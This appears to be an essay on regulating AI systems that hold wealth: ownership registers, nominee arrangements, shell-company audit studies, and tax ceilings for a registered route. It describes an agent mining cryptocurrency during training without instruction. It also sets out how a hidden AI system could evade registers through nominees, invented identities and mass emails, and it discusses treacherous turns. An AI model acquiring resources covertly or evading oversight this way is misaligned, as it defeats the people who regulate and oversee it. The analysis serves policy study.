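| Truth Terminal | Apparently Ayrey, then a foundation | Ayrey, then people acting for the foundation | The bot asked for things; Ayrey and a committee handled the main known sale | None known over money |
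| RentAHuman | The customer who connected the agent, until payment | The customer, and the platform while it holds a payment | Often unclear whether agent or customer | The customer could close a task without paying |
| Anthropic's shop | The companies running the experiment | The same companies | Claude, within limits | Claude threatened to change suppliers but could not |

The nearest thing to a counterexample comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, where researchers reported that an agent called ROME had used their computers to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to. This looks much more like an AI system acting on its own initiative than anything on RentAHuman does. But the researchers detected the mining and tightened their controls, and the agent is not known to have kept any coins.

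A ban on AI ownership would have changed very little in these cases, because no AI system held legal title to anything. Ayrey could still have managed the wallet, and Anthropic could still have run the shop that lost $200. For the same reason, the cases don't show whether a ban would stop a system determined to build up wealth. No system had to choose between obeying the person who controlled the money and finding someone else who would follow its instructions.

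The lack of known failures is more informative than the lack of known successes, because a system that had quietly succeeded would be hard to find. If many AI systems were trying to gain wealth through hired people, some would invent bank details, hire nominees who robbed them or approach people who went to the police. Newspapers would probably have reported some of these failures, since they have already covered a bot seeking a body. Such attempts are therefore probably still rare, though that could change quickly as models improve.

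## What ownership registers reveal about AI control

A hidden AI system that avoided newsworthy mistakes might leave only ordinary paperwork, such as records of a company, a director and a bank account. Officials would have to work out from this paperwork that software controlled Nadia's flats if there were a ban, or find the unregistered systems if there were a registered route. Either way, they would start with beneficial ownership rules, which governments wrote to find the criminals and tax evaders behind companies.

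### How a beneficial-ownership check works

When Petra's company opens a bank account, the bank has to find out who ultimately owns or controls the company. Under FATF's standards, it first looks for a human with a controlling stake, usually about 25 per cent. If nobody has one, or the bank doubts that the shareholder is really in charge, it looks for a human who controls the company by other means, such as a right to appoint the directors. If it still finds nobody, it records a senior manager. Company registers use similar tests, but the company supplies the information itself.

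All these tests are designed to identify a human. Open Ownership, which helps governments build ownership registers, points out in *Predictions and facts* that most national definitions therefore exclude computer programs, even though AI may gain effective control of legitimate companies.

Petra owns all of her company, so the bank identifies her and stops looking. Its record is accurate, but nobody has asked who picks the flats. If Nadia held the shares for a hidden AI system, the bank would probably record her. She ought to say whom she holds them for, but there is no human to name. Bayern's company has no members, so the bank would find no owner and would record whoever signed as its manager, even if that person decided nothing.

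On the UK register, a company that knows of nobody who meets the tests files a statement saying so instead of naming a manager. That is more honest, but it would not single out Bayern's company, because an ordinary business with five equal shareholders may file the same statement.

A hidden system could also use five nominees with 20 per cent each, so that none reached the threshold. The control test should identify whoever directs all five, but only if one of them talks or an investigator finds the messages. Large investments can also stay off the register. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network notes in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that 0.01 per cent of a listed company may be worth millions of dollars while giving no control. A system with small stakes in hundreds of listed companies would not appear as an owner of any of them, so investigators would have to find its brokerage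 account.

### Knobel's four scenarios

Knobel's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), published by the Tax Justice Network, describes four scenarios for how AI might change company ownership. In two of them, a human stays in charge and uses AI either to forge an identity or to register companies in bulk. Knobel thinks these resemble problems registrars already have with nominees and shelf companies. But a forged nominee is worse than a real one such as Nadia in at least one way, because the police cannot question an invented person.

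In Knobel's other two scenarios, an AI system controls the company. Either a person registers the company and leaves the decisions to the system, or the system both registers and runs it. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Knobel imagines somebody asking an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test its design by selling the shoe, so it uses a false identity to form a company, or buys a shelf company, and opens bank accounts remotely.

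Much of this could happen online. EU law requires member states to let founders form at least private limited companies remotely, and Estonia can register one in under two hours. Knobel thinks such "humanless companies" may already exist without anyone noticing. Open Ownership knew of no case of AI owning and controlling a company without human involvement, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because registers don't collect this information.

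Knobel compares these companies to pairs that own each other, like those in Bayern's second design. When a human sets up such a pair, an investigator can still identify him as the person in control, because he manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts. If software did those jobs, the investigator would find the software's operator, a hired signatory or nobody.

Knobel's main proposal is to widen the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already considers benefits such as a right to dividends. The wider definition would cover a founder who claimed that the AI system made all the decisions but still collected the profits. It would work less well if the system kept the profits for its own purposes, because the only human who benefited might then be Nadia, through her fee. Recording her as the beneficial owner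 would misrepresent who was in control, but it would give an injured person someone to pursue, which is one of Knobel's aims.

The Tax Justice Network suggests that registers may need to collect details of assets, bank accounts and dividends to apply the wider definition. Those details might be more useful than the owner's name. An official could use them to look for companies that had earned money for ten years without paying any of it to a human owner. This would only be a reason to ask questions, because plenty of growing businesses reinvest everything they earn.

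In ACAMS Today, Knobel also proposes that every company have at least one human who is liable for it, preferably someone living in the country. He would suspend online company formation until people can reliably tell whether a video is real. Founders could instead go to a police station or a bank to prove that they are human. Anyone taking over an existing company would have to do the same, because otherwise an AI system could buy a shelf company.

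These checks would stop the cheapest kind of nominee, an invented person, because someone has to appear at a police station. They would push a hidden system towards human nominees, with the expense and risk they involve. But Nadia would pass with her passport, and officials still wouldn't know who was instructing her.

### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

Many people buy companies from specialist firms, which are supposed to check who their customers are. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company for ordinary-sounding reasons (lower tax, limited liability and confidentiality) and asked what identity documents he would need.

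Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo document. That figure includes the 22 per cent that asked for no identity documents at all. One firm told a customer that he only had to provide a name for the new company.

Firms in developed countries were the most likely to offer a company with no identity check. On average, a customer had to approach 7.8 of them to get such an offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made one. American incorporation services were worse than firms in any country except Kenya, and those in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the worst in the United States. In a separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents.

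The researchers varied the emails at random to see what made firms more careful. Consultants from countries with a reputation for corruption, who said they worked in government procurement, got an untraceable company about as easily as a Dane or a Norwegian. Supposed terrorist financiers found it harder, but some still succeeded. Telling firms about the international rules made no clear difference. When emails to American firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, the share that ended in an offer without identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent.

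An AI system could run the same exercise for its own benefit, because it only required emails from invented people. In the international sample, 8.4 per cent of approaches produced an offer with no identity check. At that rate, fifty emails would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one such offer, if the firms' answers were independent of each other. An AI system could send fifty emails in minutes, a task that a human criminal might find tedious.

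The researchers didn't buy any of the companies, however, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. More than half of the approaches got no reply. To test whether firms were ignoring customers who seemed suspicious, the researchers sent a harmless enquiry to those that had never answered, and more than 90 per cent ignored that too.

The data is now about fifteen years old. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches, and *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results. The percentages are shares of all approaches and, as published, do not add up to exactly 100.

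| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Offer with no identification | 8.7% | 10% |
| Some identification, but not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |

A decade of new rules had not made untraceable companies noticeably harder to get. Findley and colleagues suggest that the problem may have got slightly worse, although firms also refused customers more often. They are cautious about the comparison because the second round used a different list of firms. The second round also predates AI systems that could carry on such a correspondence convincingly, and no later round is known.

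A company is of limited use without a bank account, so for *Behavioural Institutionalism* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman wrote to 12,000 banks and other financial firms on behalf of twelve companies with different levels of risk. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that banks were still willing to accept customers who might be at high risk of financial crime. Like the firms that sell companies, the banks paid little attention to how risky the customer looked.

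Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Signatures for Sale*, found that 14 per cent of the firms willing to do business offered a nominee service unprompted. Some firms advertised a "nominee beneficial owner", which is a contradiction in terms, because the beneficial owner is supposed to be the person behind the nominee. Most nominee arrangements are legal and harmless, so a bank that sees Nadia's name on the documents learns very little about whether anything is wrong.

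In the original experiment, one American firm told a supposed terrorist financier that it would want at least $5,000 a month to find someone to put their name on a company and set up its bank accounts. Nadia earns roughly that much in the earlier example. The firm may not have meant the price seriously, since most of its reply was abuse.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States has moved away from ownership registers. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, about 32 million companies were supposed to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In March 2025, after a series of court orders suspended and revived the requirement, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information exempt Americans had already reported. According to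 Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, about 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, fewer than one in a thousand of the original 32 million.

Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* (2026) lists FinCEN's reasons, which included privacy, the burden on businesses and its other ways of getting the information. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026). They argue that the Treasury has in effect repealed a law that only Congress can repeal. They also say a foreign company can avoid the remaining reporting duty by setting up an American subsidiary, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026).

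The states have asked the court to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to finish by February 2027, according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes it is unclear whether deletion has begun. The exemption stays in force in the meantime.

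An ownerless company like Bayern's would not have to tell FinCEN who controlled it, and might not be asked until it applied for a bank account. American banks must still identify the people behind a company when it opens an account, though FinCEN has to revise that rule too. A company that dealt only in cryptocurrency from its own wallet might never need an account.

European countries do have ownership registers, but *Analyzing Worldwide Corporate Opacity* (2024) notes that they have generally not been public since a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in November 2022. The authorities can still use them, but a tenant wondering about her landlord, or a supplier who has never met anyone from the company, would usually find it harder than before to check who owns the company.

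The UK register is public, but for years nobody verified what companies put in it. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr XXXXXX and for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Companies House, which keeps the register, began requiring identity checks in November 2025, starting with new directors and owners. This should make invented people much harder to register. The checks won't reveal who instructs a real person, because they only confirm that person's identity.

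FATF's standards deal more directly with nominees. In 2022 it revised its recommendation on companies to let countries choose between making nominees disclose whom they act for, licensing them, and banning them. Nielson and Sharman hoped the change would lead to more enforcement, because they thought the existing rules "do not enforce themselves". The wording also leaves a gap for AI systems, because FATF defines the party who instructs a nominee as an individual or a legal person, and an AI system is neither. Nadia could argue that she had no such party to disclose, much as she could argue under British law that software cannot be a shadow director.

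Governments could close that gap with a one-sentence rule requiring nominees to disclose any AI system whose instructions they follow. They could also ask on forms whether software makes a company's decisions without human review. A dishonest company would lie, but prosecutors could then charge it with making a false statement.

### What registration adds to finding the rest

Authorities would learn about the AI systems that use a registered route. For example, the A-corp's ownership record would list a human for each company. Supporters also need the route to help with systems that don't use it, because those are the most likely to have something to hide.

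A register could help by making unregistered AI control unusual. In an imaginary country, software seems to make all the decisions for 10,000 company bank accounts. Honest owners are behind 9,900 of them, and hidden AI systems are behind the other 100. An investigator who picks an account at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding a hidden system. If 9,000 of the honest owners register, only 1,000 accounts are left to investigate. Hidden systems are still behind 100 of these, so the chance rises to 10 per cent. The investigator has learned nothing new about any hidden system but has far fewer innocent accounts to check.

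A ban doesn't narrow the search in this way. Petra may lawfully follow her software's advice under a bill like Ohio's, so it remains normal for an account to look as if software runs it.

The improvement depends on honest owners registering. If only a fifth of them did, about 8,000 accounts would be left and the investigator's chance would be just over 1 per cent, hardly better than before. Petra already owns her flats, so she gains little by registering voluntarily. The law would probably have to require registration from anyone who leaves a company's decisions to software, and it would need a definition harder to escape than Argentina's.

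The same requirement would make failure to register an offence in itself. The police could act against Nadia's unregistered arrangement before it had harmed anyone, just as they can close an unlicensed bar without proving that it served children. They would still have to prove that software was making the decisions.

Hidden systems could also register falsely, with Nadia and others like her posing as honest owners. If half of the 100 did so, the chance that any one of the 950 unregistered accounts was controlled by a hidden system would fall to about 5 per cent. The other 50 systems would be among 9,050 registered accounts, which officials would have less reason to examine. A register that nobody audits could therefore make some hidden systems harder to find.

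The United States would be a difficult place to start, because ordinary companies there no longer report their owners to the federal government. An A-corp would have to disclose more than its competitors. An AI system could avoid that disclosure by using an ordinary LLC, and the LLC's silence about its owners would not look unusual.

Investigators also need a way to tell when software is running an account. Constant activity, payments for computing power and no spending by any human owner might be signs, but an ordinary online business could show all of them. There is no known published test of how well banks can distinguish accounts run by software from those run by people.

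Registers have helped to expose other kinds of hidden networks. British criminals have set up large numbers of tiny companies to claim tax reliefs meant for small employers. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* describes one investigation in which the companies shared postcodes, naming patterns and ownership, and their original British directors had resigned and been replaced. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, Denmark's financial intelligence unit has linked the company register to its database of suspicious transaction reports so that it can search for connected groups automatically.

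These methods work better against an AI system with fifty nominees than against one with a single nominee, because fifty companies are more likely to have something in common. That adds to the risk the system takes by spreading assets among many people. But an AI system could give each company a different address, name and adviser more easily than a criminal gang could. It might also read the same published research on detection as the investigators.

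Somebody then has to act on the warning signs. The company-formation firms in the experiments received emails from a supposed procurement consultant in a country known for corruption, and most of those that replied handled the request as usual. Adding "may be run by unregistered software" to a bank's list of warning signs would probably achieve little by itself. The effect of mentioning the Internal Revenue Service suggests that firms pay more attention when they fear a particular enforcer. Findley and colleagues also found near-perfect records in several countries that regulate the firms selling companies.

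In the example at the start, a registered route left less wealth hidden than a ban only if the authorities could trace more than 70 per cent of the assets. If systems truthfully registered 60 per cent, the authorities would have to find more than a quarter of the rest, and if systems registered 40 per cent, more than half. Nothing in the record of ownership registers suggests that the authorities could find half, and even a quarter looks ambitious.

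## Who would use a registered route, and how heavily it could be taxed

Officials are unlikely to find many hidden systems, so a registered route depends on systems choosing to register. An AI system acting for its own purposes would compare the tax it would pay if it registered with the cost of hiding, which includes paying people to hold its property and losing money when some of them steal. A government therefore has to keep the tax below the cost of hiding if it wants such systems to register.

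### The highest tax a system would accept

In the earlier example, a system with £1 million earned 20 per cent a year, paid its nominees 5 per cent of the balance and lost another 5 per cent to theft, so its wealth grew by 8.3 per cent a year. If it could instead register, hold the flats securely and pay 30 per cent tax on its returns, it would earn £200,000 in the first year, pay £60,000 and keep £140,000, which is growth of 14 per cent. At a tax rate of 70 per cent, it would keep only £60,000, which is growth of 6 per cent, so it would do better using nominees such as Nadia.

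If *r* is the yearly return and *g* is the yearly growth of hidden assets, the two routes are equally good when the tax rate *t* is:

*t* = 1 − *g* / *r*

With a return of 20 per cent and hidden growth of 8.3 per cent, the tax on the registered route could be at most about 58 per cent. This ceiling falls quickly as proxies get cheaper.

| Yearly cost of hiding | Growth of hidden assets | Highest tax on returns |
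|---|---|---|
| 5% fee, 5% theft | 8.3% | 58% |
| 8% fee, 1% theft | 9.3% | 54% |
| No fee, 5% lost to frozen accounts | 14% | 30% |
| 2% fee, 2% theft | 15.2% | 24% |
| 1% fee, 1% theft | 17.6% | 12% |

The third row covers an AI system that invents a nominee instead of hiring one. If AI systems learned to pass banks' identity checks reliably, hiding would become more profitable for them than registering and paying a 50 per cent tax. Strict identity checks therefore also protect tax revenue.

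The highest tax rate a system would accept is also lower for better investors. A system that earned 50 per cent a year would still grow by about 35 per cent after its nominees' fees and theft, so it would register only if the tax were no more than 29 per cent. One that earned 10 per cent would shrink slightly if it stayed hidden, so it should register at any rate below 100 per cent. Under a single rate on returns, the fastest-growing systems would therefore be the first to avoid registering, although these are the ones a government would most want to watch.

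A yearly tax on the whole balance would avoid this problem. Nominees also take a share of the balance, so the rate of return doesn't affect the comparison, and every system in the example would accept a tax of up to 9.75 per cent of its assets. But somebody would have to value those assets every year, which is easy for a bank deposit but hard for a private company.

The example so far assumes that Nadia pays no tax, which is unrealistic for flats, because she is the owner on record and the tax authority would expect her to declare the rent. If she paid 20 per cent of the returns in ordinary tax, hidden assets would grow by only 4.7 per cent a year, and the tax ceiling on the registered route would rise to about 77 per cent. The ceiling would stay at 58 per cent if the hidden assets were cryptocurrency that nobody declares.

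Petra could also take profits out of an A-corp as dividends, which would reduce what the system keeps, as a tax does. If the state took 30 per cent of the returns, she could take about another 28 per cent before the system would do better in hiding. Arbel and colleagues think an owner might prefer to leave some of the profits in the company and, as a salary, let a successful AI manager spend some of the assets on its own goals.

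Developers would also want to be paid. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI companies could receive a share of what their creations earn. The developer's share would reduce what was left for Petra or the state.

### What it took to get informal firms to register

The calculation assumes that a system registers as soon as it would gain by doing so. Human businesses don't always do this. In *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms in Sri Lanka* (2013), the economists de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff offered unregistered firms different inducements to register. Explaining the process and refunding the fees made no difference. A payment worth between half a month's and one month's profits for a typical firm led about a fifth of firms to register, and a payment worth two months' profits led about half to do so.

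The firms had some reason to hesitate. Those that registered had higher average profits 15 to 31 months later, but mostly because a few grew quickly.

*Does inducing informal firms to formalize make sense?* (Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues, 2018) describes a later trial in Benin of a new legal status that was simple and free. Few firms registered when they received only information. A full package that included visits, training, and help with opening a bank account and dealing with the tax office raised registration by about 16 percentage points, but the personal assistance was expensive. Larger firms and those that already resembled registered ones were the most likely to register.

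The Sri Lankan payments give a rough idea of how much a system might need to gain from registering. At a tax of 30 per cent, the system in the example would be £57,000 better off after a year if it registered, or about three and a half months' profits. At 50 per cent it would gain £17,000, or about one month's profits, and a payment of that size persuaded only a fifth of the Sri Lankan firms to register. If AI systems were as reluctant, a tax of 50 per cent would be too high to get most of them to register, even though it is below the ceiling.

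AI systems might be less reluctant to register than the Sri Lankan firms were, because a system would gain every year, while the firms received only one payment. Software is also less likely than a busy shopkeeper to put off the paperwork. But a hidden system may have more to explain. The most common reason the firms gave for not registering was a problem over land ownership, and a system with £1 million of flats in Nadia's name would have a similar problem, because it could not register them without revealing how it got them and who had been pretending to own them. A government that wanted such systems to register might have to offer an amnesty, which would be unpopular, especially if some of the money came from fraud.

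The trials also provide little evidence about systems that plan to break the law. A system that wanted to buy stolen data would have little use for money in an account that officials could inspect, however low the tax.

### Making registration compulsory

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to register A-corps voluntarily, because lenders and suppliers would rather deal with a company that has assets and a reputation to lose. But they doubt this would be enough, partly because many victims, like the cyclist hit by the lorry, never choose whom they deal with and so have no chance to ask for a certificate.

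Some AI systems would also lie about being registered. Some customers would prefer not to know whether a system is registered, such as a money launderer or a website that profits from whatever its users post. Others would have nothing to hide but would skip the check because it takes time and might lose them a sale.

They therefore propose requiring an AI system to be registered and to show its credentials before it does anything economically significant, and requiring the business it deals with to check them. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm. Unregistered systems would lose access to the ordinary financial system, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties.

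A national register would hold a public key for each A-corp, so a supplier's computer could verify a purchase in a fraction of a second. The supplier would normally learn which A-corp was buying but not who owned it, though investigators could identify the owner later.

Arbel and colleagues do not want to burden ordinary shoppers, so people acting for themselves would not need credentials. But that exemption would cover Nadia. Compulsory registration would therefore prevent a hidden system from doing much of what it could otherwise do by itself, and make human nominees more valuable to it.

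It could still make them more expensive. If Nadia risked prosecution and raised her fee from 5 to 8 per cent of the balance, while theft stayed at 5 per cent, the ceiling on the tax would rise from 58 to about 76 per cent. A government that neglected penalties for nominees would therefore have to keep its tax on registered systems lower.

Arbel and colleagues also describe a milder version that would apply only to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and driving. This version would be easier to pass and would still protect the cyclist. But a system that only bought flats and rented them out might never have to register. A system could also register in a country with lower taxes, unless large economies refused to recognise companies from places that did not meet a minimum standard.

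### More wealth, with more of it in view

A registered system would end up with more money than a hidden one unless the tax was close to the ceiling. The table shows what happens to £1 million over ten years at a return of 20 per cent.

| Route | System's wealth after ten years | Tax paid over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, through nominees | £2.2 million | None |
| Registered, no tax | £6.2 million | None |
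| Registered, 30% tax | £3.7 million | £1.2 million |
| Registered, 50% tax | £2.6 million | £1.6 million |
| Registered, 58% tax | £2.2 million | £1.7 million |

At 30 per cent, the authorities can see the system's assets and collect £1.2 million, but the system controls two-thirds more than it would have in hiding. At 58 per cent, the registered system is no richer than the hidden one, and the public gains £1.7 million. A government worried about how much AI systems accumulate should therefore want a tax near that ceiling. But systems would gain almost nothing by registering at that rate, so few would do it. The government would also have to guess where the ceiling is, because nobody knows what proxies cost.

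Suppose that under a ban, AI systems would direct £100 million after ten years, and the authorities could trace a tenth of it. If a registered route with a 30 per cent tax attracted half of these systems, that half would direct about £84 million instead of £50 million. The other half would still direct £50 million, of which the authorities could trace £5 million. AI systems would then direct about £134 million in total, a third more than under the ban, but the hidden amount would fall from £90 million to £45 million.

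This is more favourable to registration than the example at the start, in which the total tripled and the authorities had to trace more than 70 per cent of it. Here the total grows by only a third, so they have to trace about 33 per cent of it, and registered assets alone make up 63 per cent. The result depends on half the systems registering honestly.

The extra wealth would come mainly from ordinary investors rather than the best ones. The wealth of a system that earned 7 per cent a year would shrink to £0.7 million if it used nominees, but could reach £1.6 million if it registered and paid the 30 per cent tax. A system that earned 50 per cent would end up with about £20 million either way, so it would have no reason to register. A registered route taxed at 30 per cent would create many moderately wealthy AI systems that a ban would have kept poor, but the few growing fastest might not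 use it.

### Whether AI systems would end up owning everything

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in wealth, so critics of AI property rights expect AI systems to end up with nearly all the capital, however honestly they report it. In another invented example, AI systems start with 1 per cent of all wealth and people's investments grow by 5 per cent a year. AI wealth would overtake human wealth in nearly 150 years if it was hidden and grew by 8.3 per cent a year, or in about 56 years if it grew by 14 per cent a year on the registered route.

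Returns would probably fall long before then. People could also have AI systems invest for them, so their wealth might grow much faster than 5 per cent. But then AI systems would also decide how to use most of the human share, as Petra's already does.

A reader asked Salib and Goldstein whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. They again relied partly on comparative advantage, but they also mentioned cost disease, in which work that machines have not made cheaper takes up a growing share of spending, as happened when manufacturing became more productive. That might keep wages up for a while, but it does not stop AI systems from saving more of their income than people do.

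In their later piece for Windfall Trust, Goldstein and Salib accept that AI systems would take some resources from people, but argue that the economy would grow faster if AI systems worked for themselves. In their example, if AI systems consumed half of everything, people would still be better off once the economy was more than twice the size it would have been without AI rights. If rights raised growth from 3 to 5 per cent a year, that would take about 36 years. If AI systems took nine-tenths, the economy would have to be ten times as large, which would take about 120 years.

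Goldstein and Salib's historical evidence suggests a smaller gain. One study they cite found that freeing Russia's serfs raised GDP by nearly 18 per cent. An economy 18 per cent larger could give AI systems about 15 per cent of its output before people were worse off, which is far less than half. Freedom might also raise the growth rate permanently, as Goldstein and Salib expect, because free workers have more reason to innovate. But serfs held back effort because they were people with lives of their own, and a developer may be able to train an AI system to work hard without pay.

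Goldstein and Salib would deal with inequality by taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems own them. In the example, this could work well if people saved the money they received. With a tax of 30 per cent, the AI share of wealth would eventually level off at 60 per cent instead of approaching 100, because people would receive a growing sum each year and invest it. At 50 per cent, it would level off at a third. If people spent everything they received, the AI share would keep rising. A redistribution policy therefore needs both a tax and a plan for what happens to the money, such as a public investment fund.

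Arbel and colleagues add that even without A-corps, the profits from automation will go to somebody, quite possibly the few companies that own the technology. They think taxes might discourage AI systems less than people, since the systems may have no clear sense of leisure and so no reason to work less. They may be right about effort, but their argument doesn't address the fact that a heavily taxed system can hide its money instead of working less.

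Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, accepts that people might one day do no useful work and live entirely off what they own. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that their property could still be safe, because an AI system with assets would have a stake in the legal system and would worry that if others seized human property, its own might be next. He compares this to Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, but nobody would feel that their own property was safe afterwards.

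He also points to Soviet Russia, where output collapsed after the Bolsheviks confiscated industry. A civil war was going on at the same time, so confiscation cannot be the only cause.

Filan was not convinced when he interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *48* (2026). He pointed out that Alaskans produce things other Americans want, and suggested that if people produced nothing, AI systems could take property from those who were no longer useful and leave everyone else's alone. Assadi replied that today's best AI system will also become obsolete, and that if it had savings by then, it would not want others to be used to taking property from the obsolete.

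That is a good reply if AI systems keep being replaced by better ones and no single group can take over. Assadi says the argument fails if one system quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else, and he thinks there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance of runaway software improvement that could produce such a system. He does not say people would keep a large share of the world's wealth. Petra could keep all her flats for life while her share of the economy, and her influence over it, became negligible.

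Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, worries about that loss of influence. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit criticises economists for assuming that the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do, will be structured much like today's. Redistribution relies on one such assumption, that governments will still answer to people. Governments now need people's work and taxes, but a government that got most of its revenue from AI-run companies would have less reason to care what unemployed voters wanted and more reason to please the companies.

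Arbel and colleagues reply that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is true at first, and a high tax introduced early could help keep it true by slowing the growth of AI wealth while voters still have influence. The reply is less reassuring fifty years later, when the AI taxpayers might be richer than the government. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing out the gains but sets aside how the state would raise the money, which would be limited by how much the taxpayers were willing to report.

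### Caps, licences and seizure

A government could instead cap the wealth of each registered system at, say, £2 million. At a tax of 30 per cent, the system in the example would reach the cap in a little over five years and then have £280,000 a year that it could not add to its registered assets. The cap would act as a 100 per cent tax on that money, so the system would do better to give it to Nadia, whose flats would be harder to notice because the system also had a respectable registered business. It could also set up several A-corps, each below the cap, unless officials could tell that the same system was running them all. A cap would therefore limit registered wealth but probably increase the amount hidden.

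Arbel and colleagues mention licences that would let an A-corp grow as it built up a record of trustworthy behaviour. This is better than a fixed cap because a system that hid money could lose permission to grow, so it would always have a reason to stay registered. But a system could behave well only until it was large enough to do serious damage. Safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and a licence based on good behaviour would reward a system for preparing one.

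Arbel and colleagues answer that a system planning a treacherous turn would gather resources anyway, in less visible ways, whereas a court could confiscate an A-corp's assets or dissolve it. They also expect other A-corps to help stop a rogue because they benefit from an orderly market, which is plausible if those A-corps run on different models with different goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest requiring variety in how developers train their models, so that AI systems do not all end up with the same goals. This rule would take nothing from registered systems, so it should not give them a reason to hide assets.

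Rules about what AI systems may do with their money would also drive fewer of them out of registration than a cap would. If the law kept A-corps out of critical sectors, a system that only rented out flats would lose nothing by staying registered. A system trying to buy a power station might turn to Nadia, but a power station is much harder to buy unnoticed than a flat.

These rules can be enforced only against an entity that a court can fine or close. Salib and Goldstein argue more generally that AI systems must have basic private law rights before they can be given any further duties. If the law did not recognise an AI system, Ohio would have no licence to withdraw from it, although the state could still impose duties on the system's operator.

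The risk of seizure has the largest effect on the choice between registering and hiding. If a registered system paying 30 per cent tax also faced a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything to the government, its expected growth would fall from 14 to 8.3 per cent, the same as it would get in hiding. If hidden assets faced that risk instead, the highest tax a system would pay before choosing to hide would rise from 58 to about 86 per cent. Governments should therefore threaten to seize hidden assets they find and be very reluctant to seize declared ones.

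Systems might not believe such a promise. A commenter on *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, asked whether people would pass a law to confiscate AI wealth once there was enough of it. Another replied that people would eventually lose more from the end of trade than they gained from the seizure, and recalled a model in which this took 1,661 rounds of trade. If that is roughly right, the first systems to register would be most at risk, because people would lose little by confiscating their assets.

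The second commenter added that blockchain technology could make assets hard to confiscate. That would reassure an AI system considering registration, but it would also stop a court from taking the money after a real crime. A better safeguard might be a rule that only a court could seize registered assets, and only for proven wrongdoing. By Assadi's argument, people would have their own reason to follow this rule, since they would not want AI systems to learn that the strong may take property from the weak.
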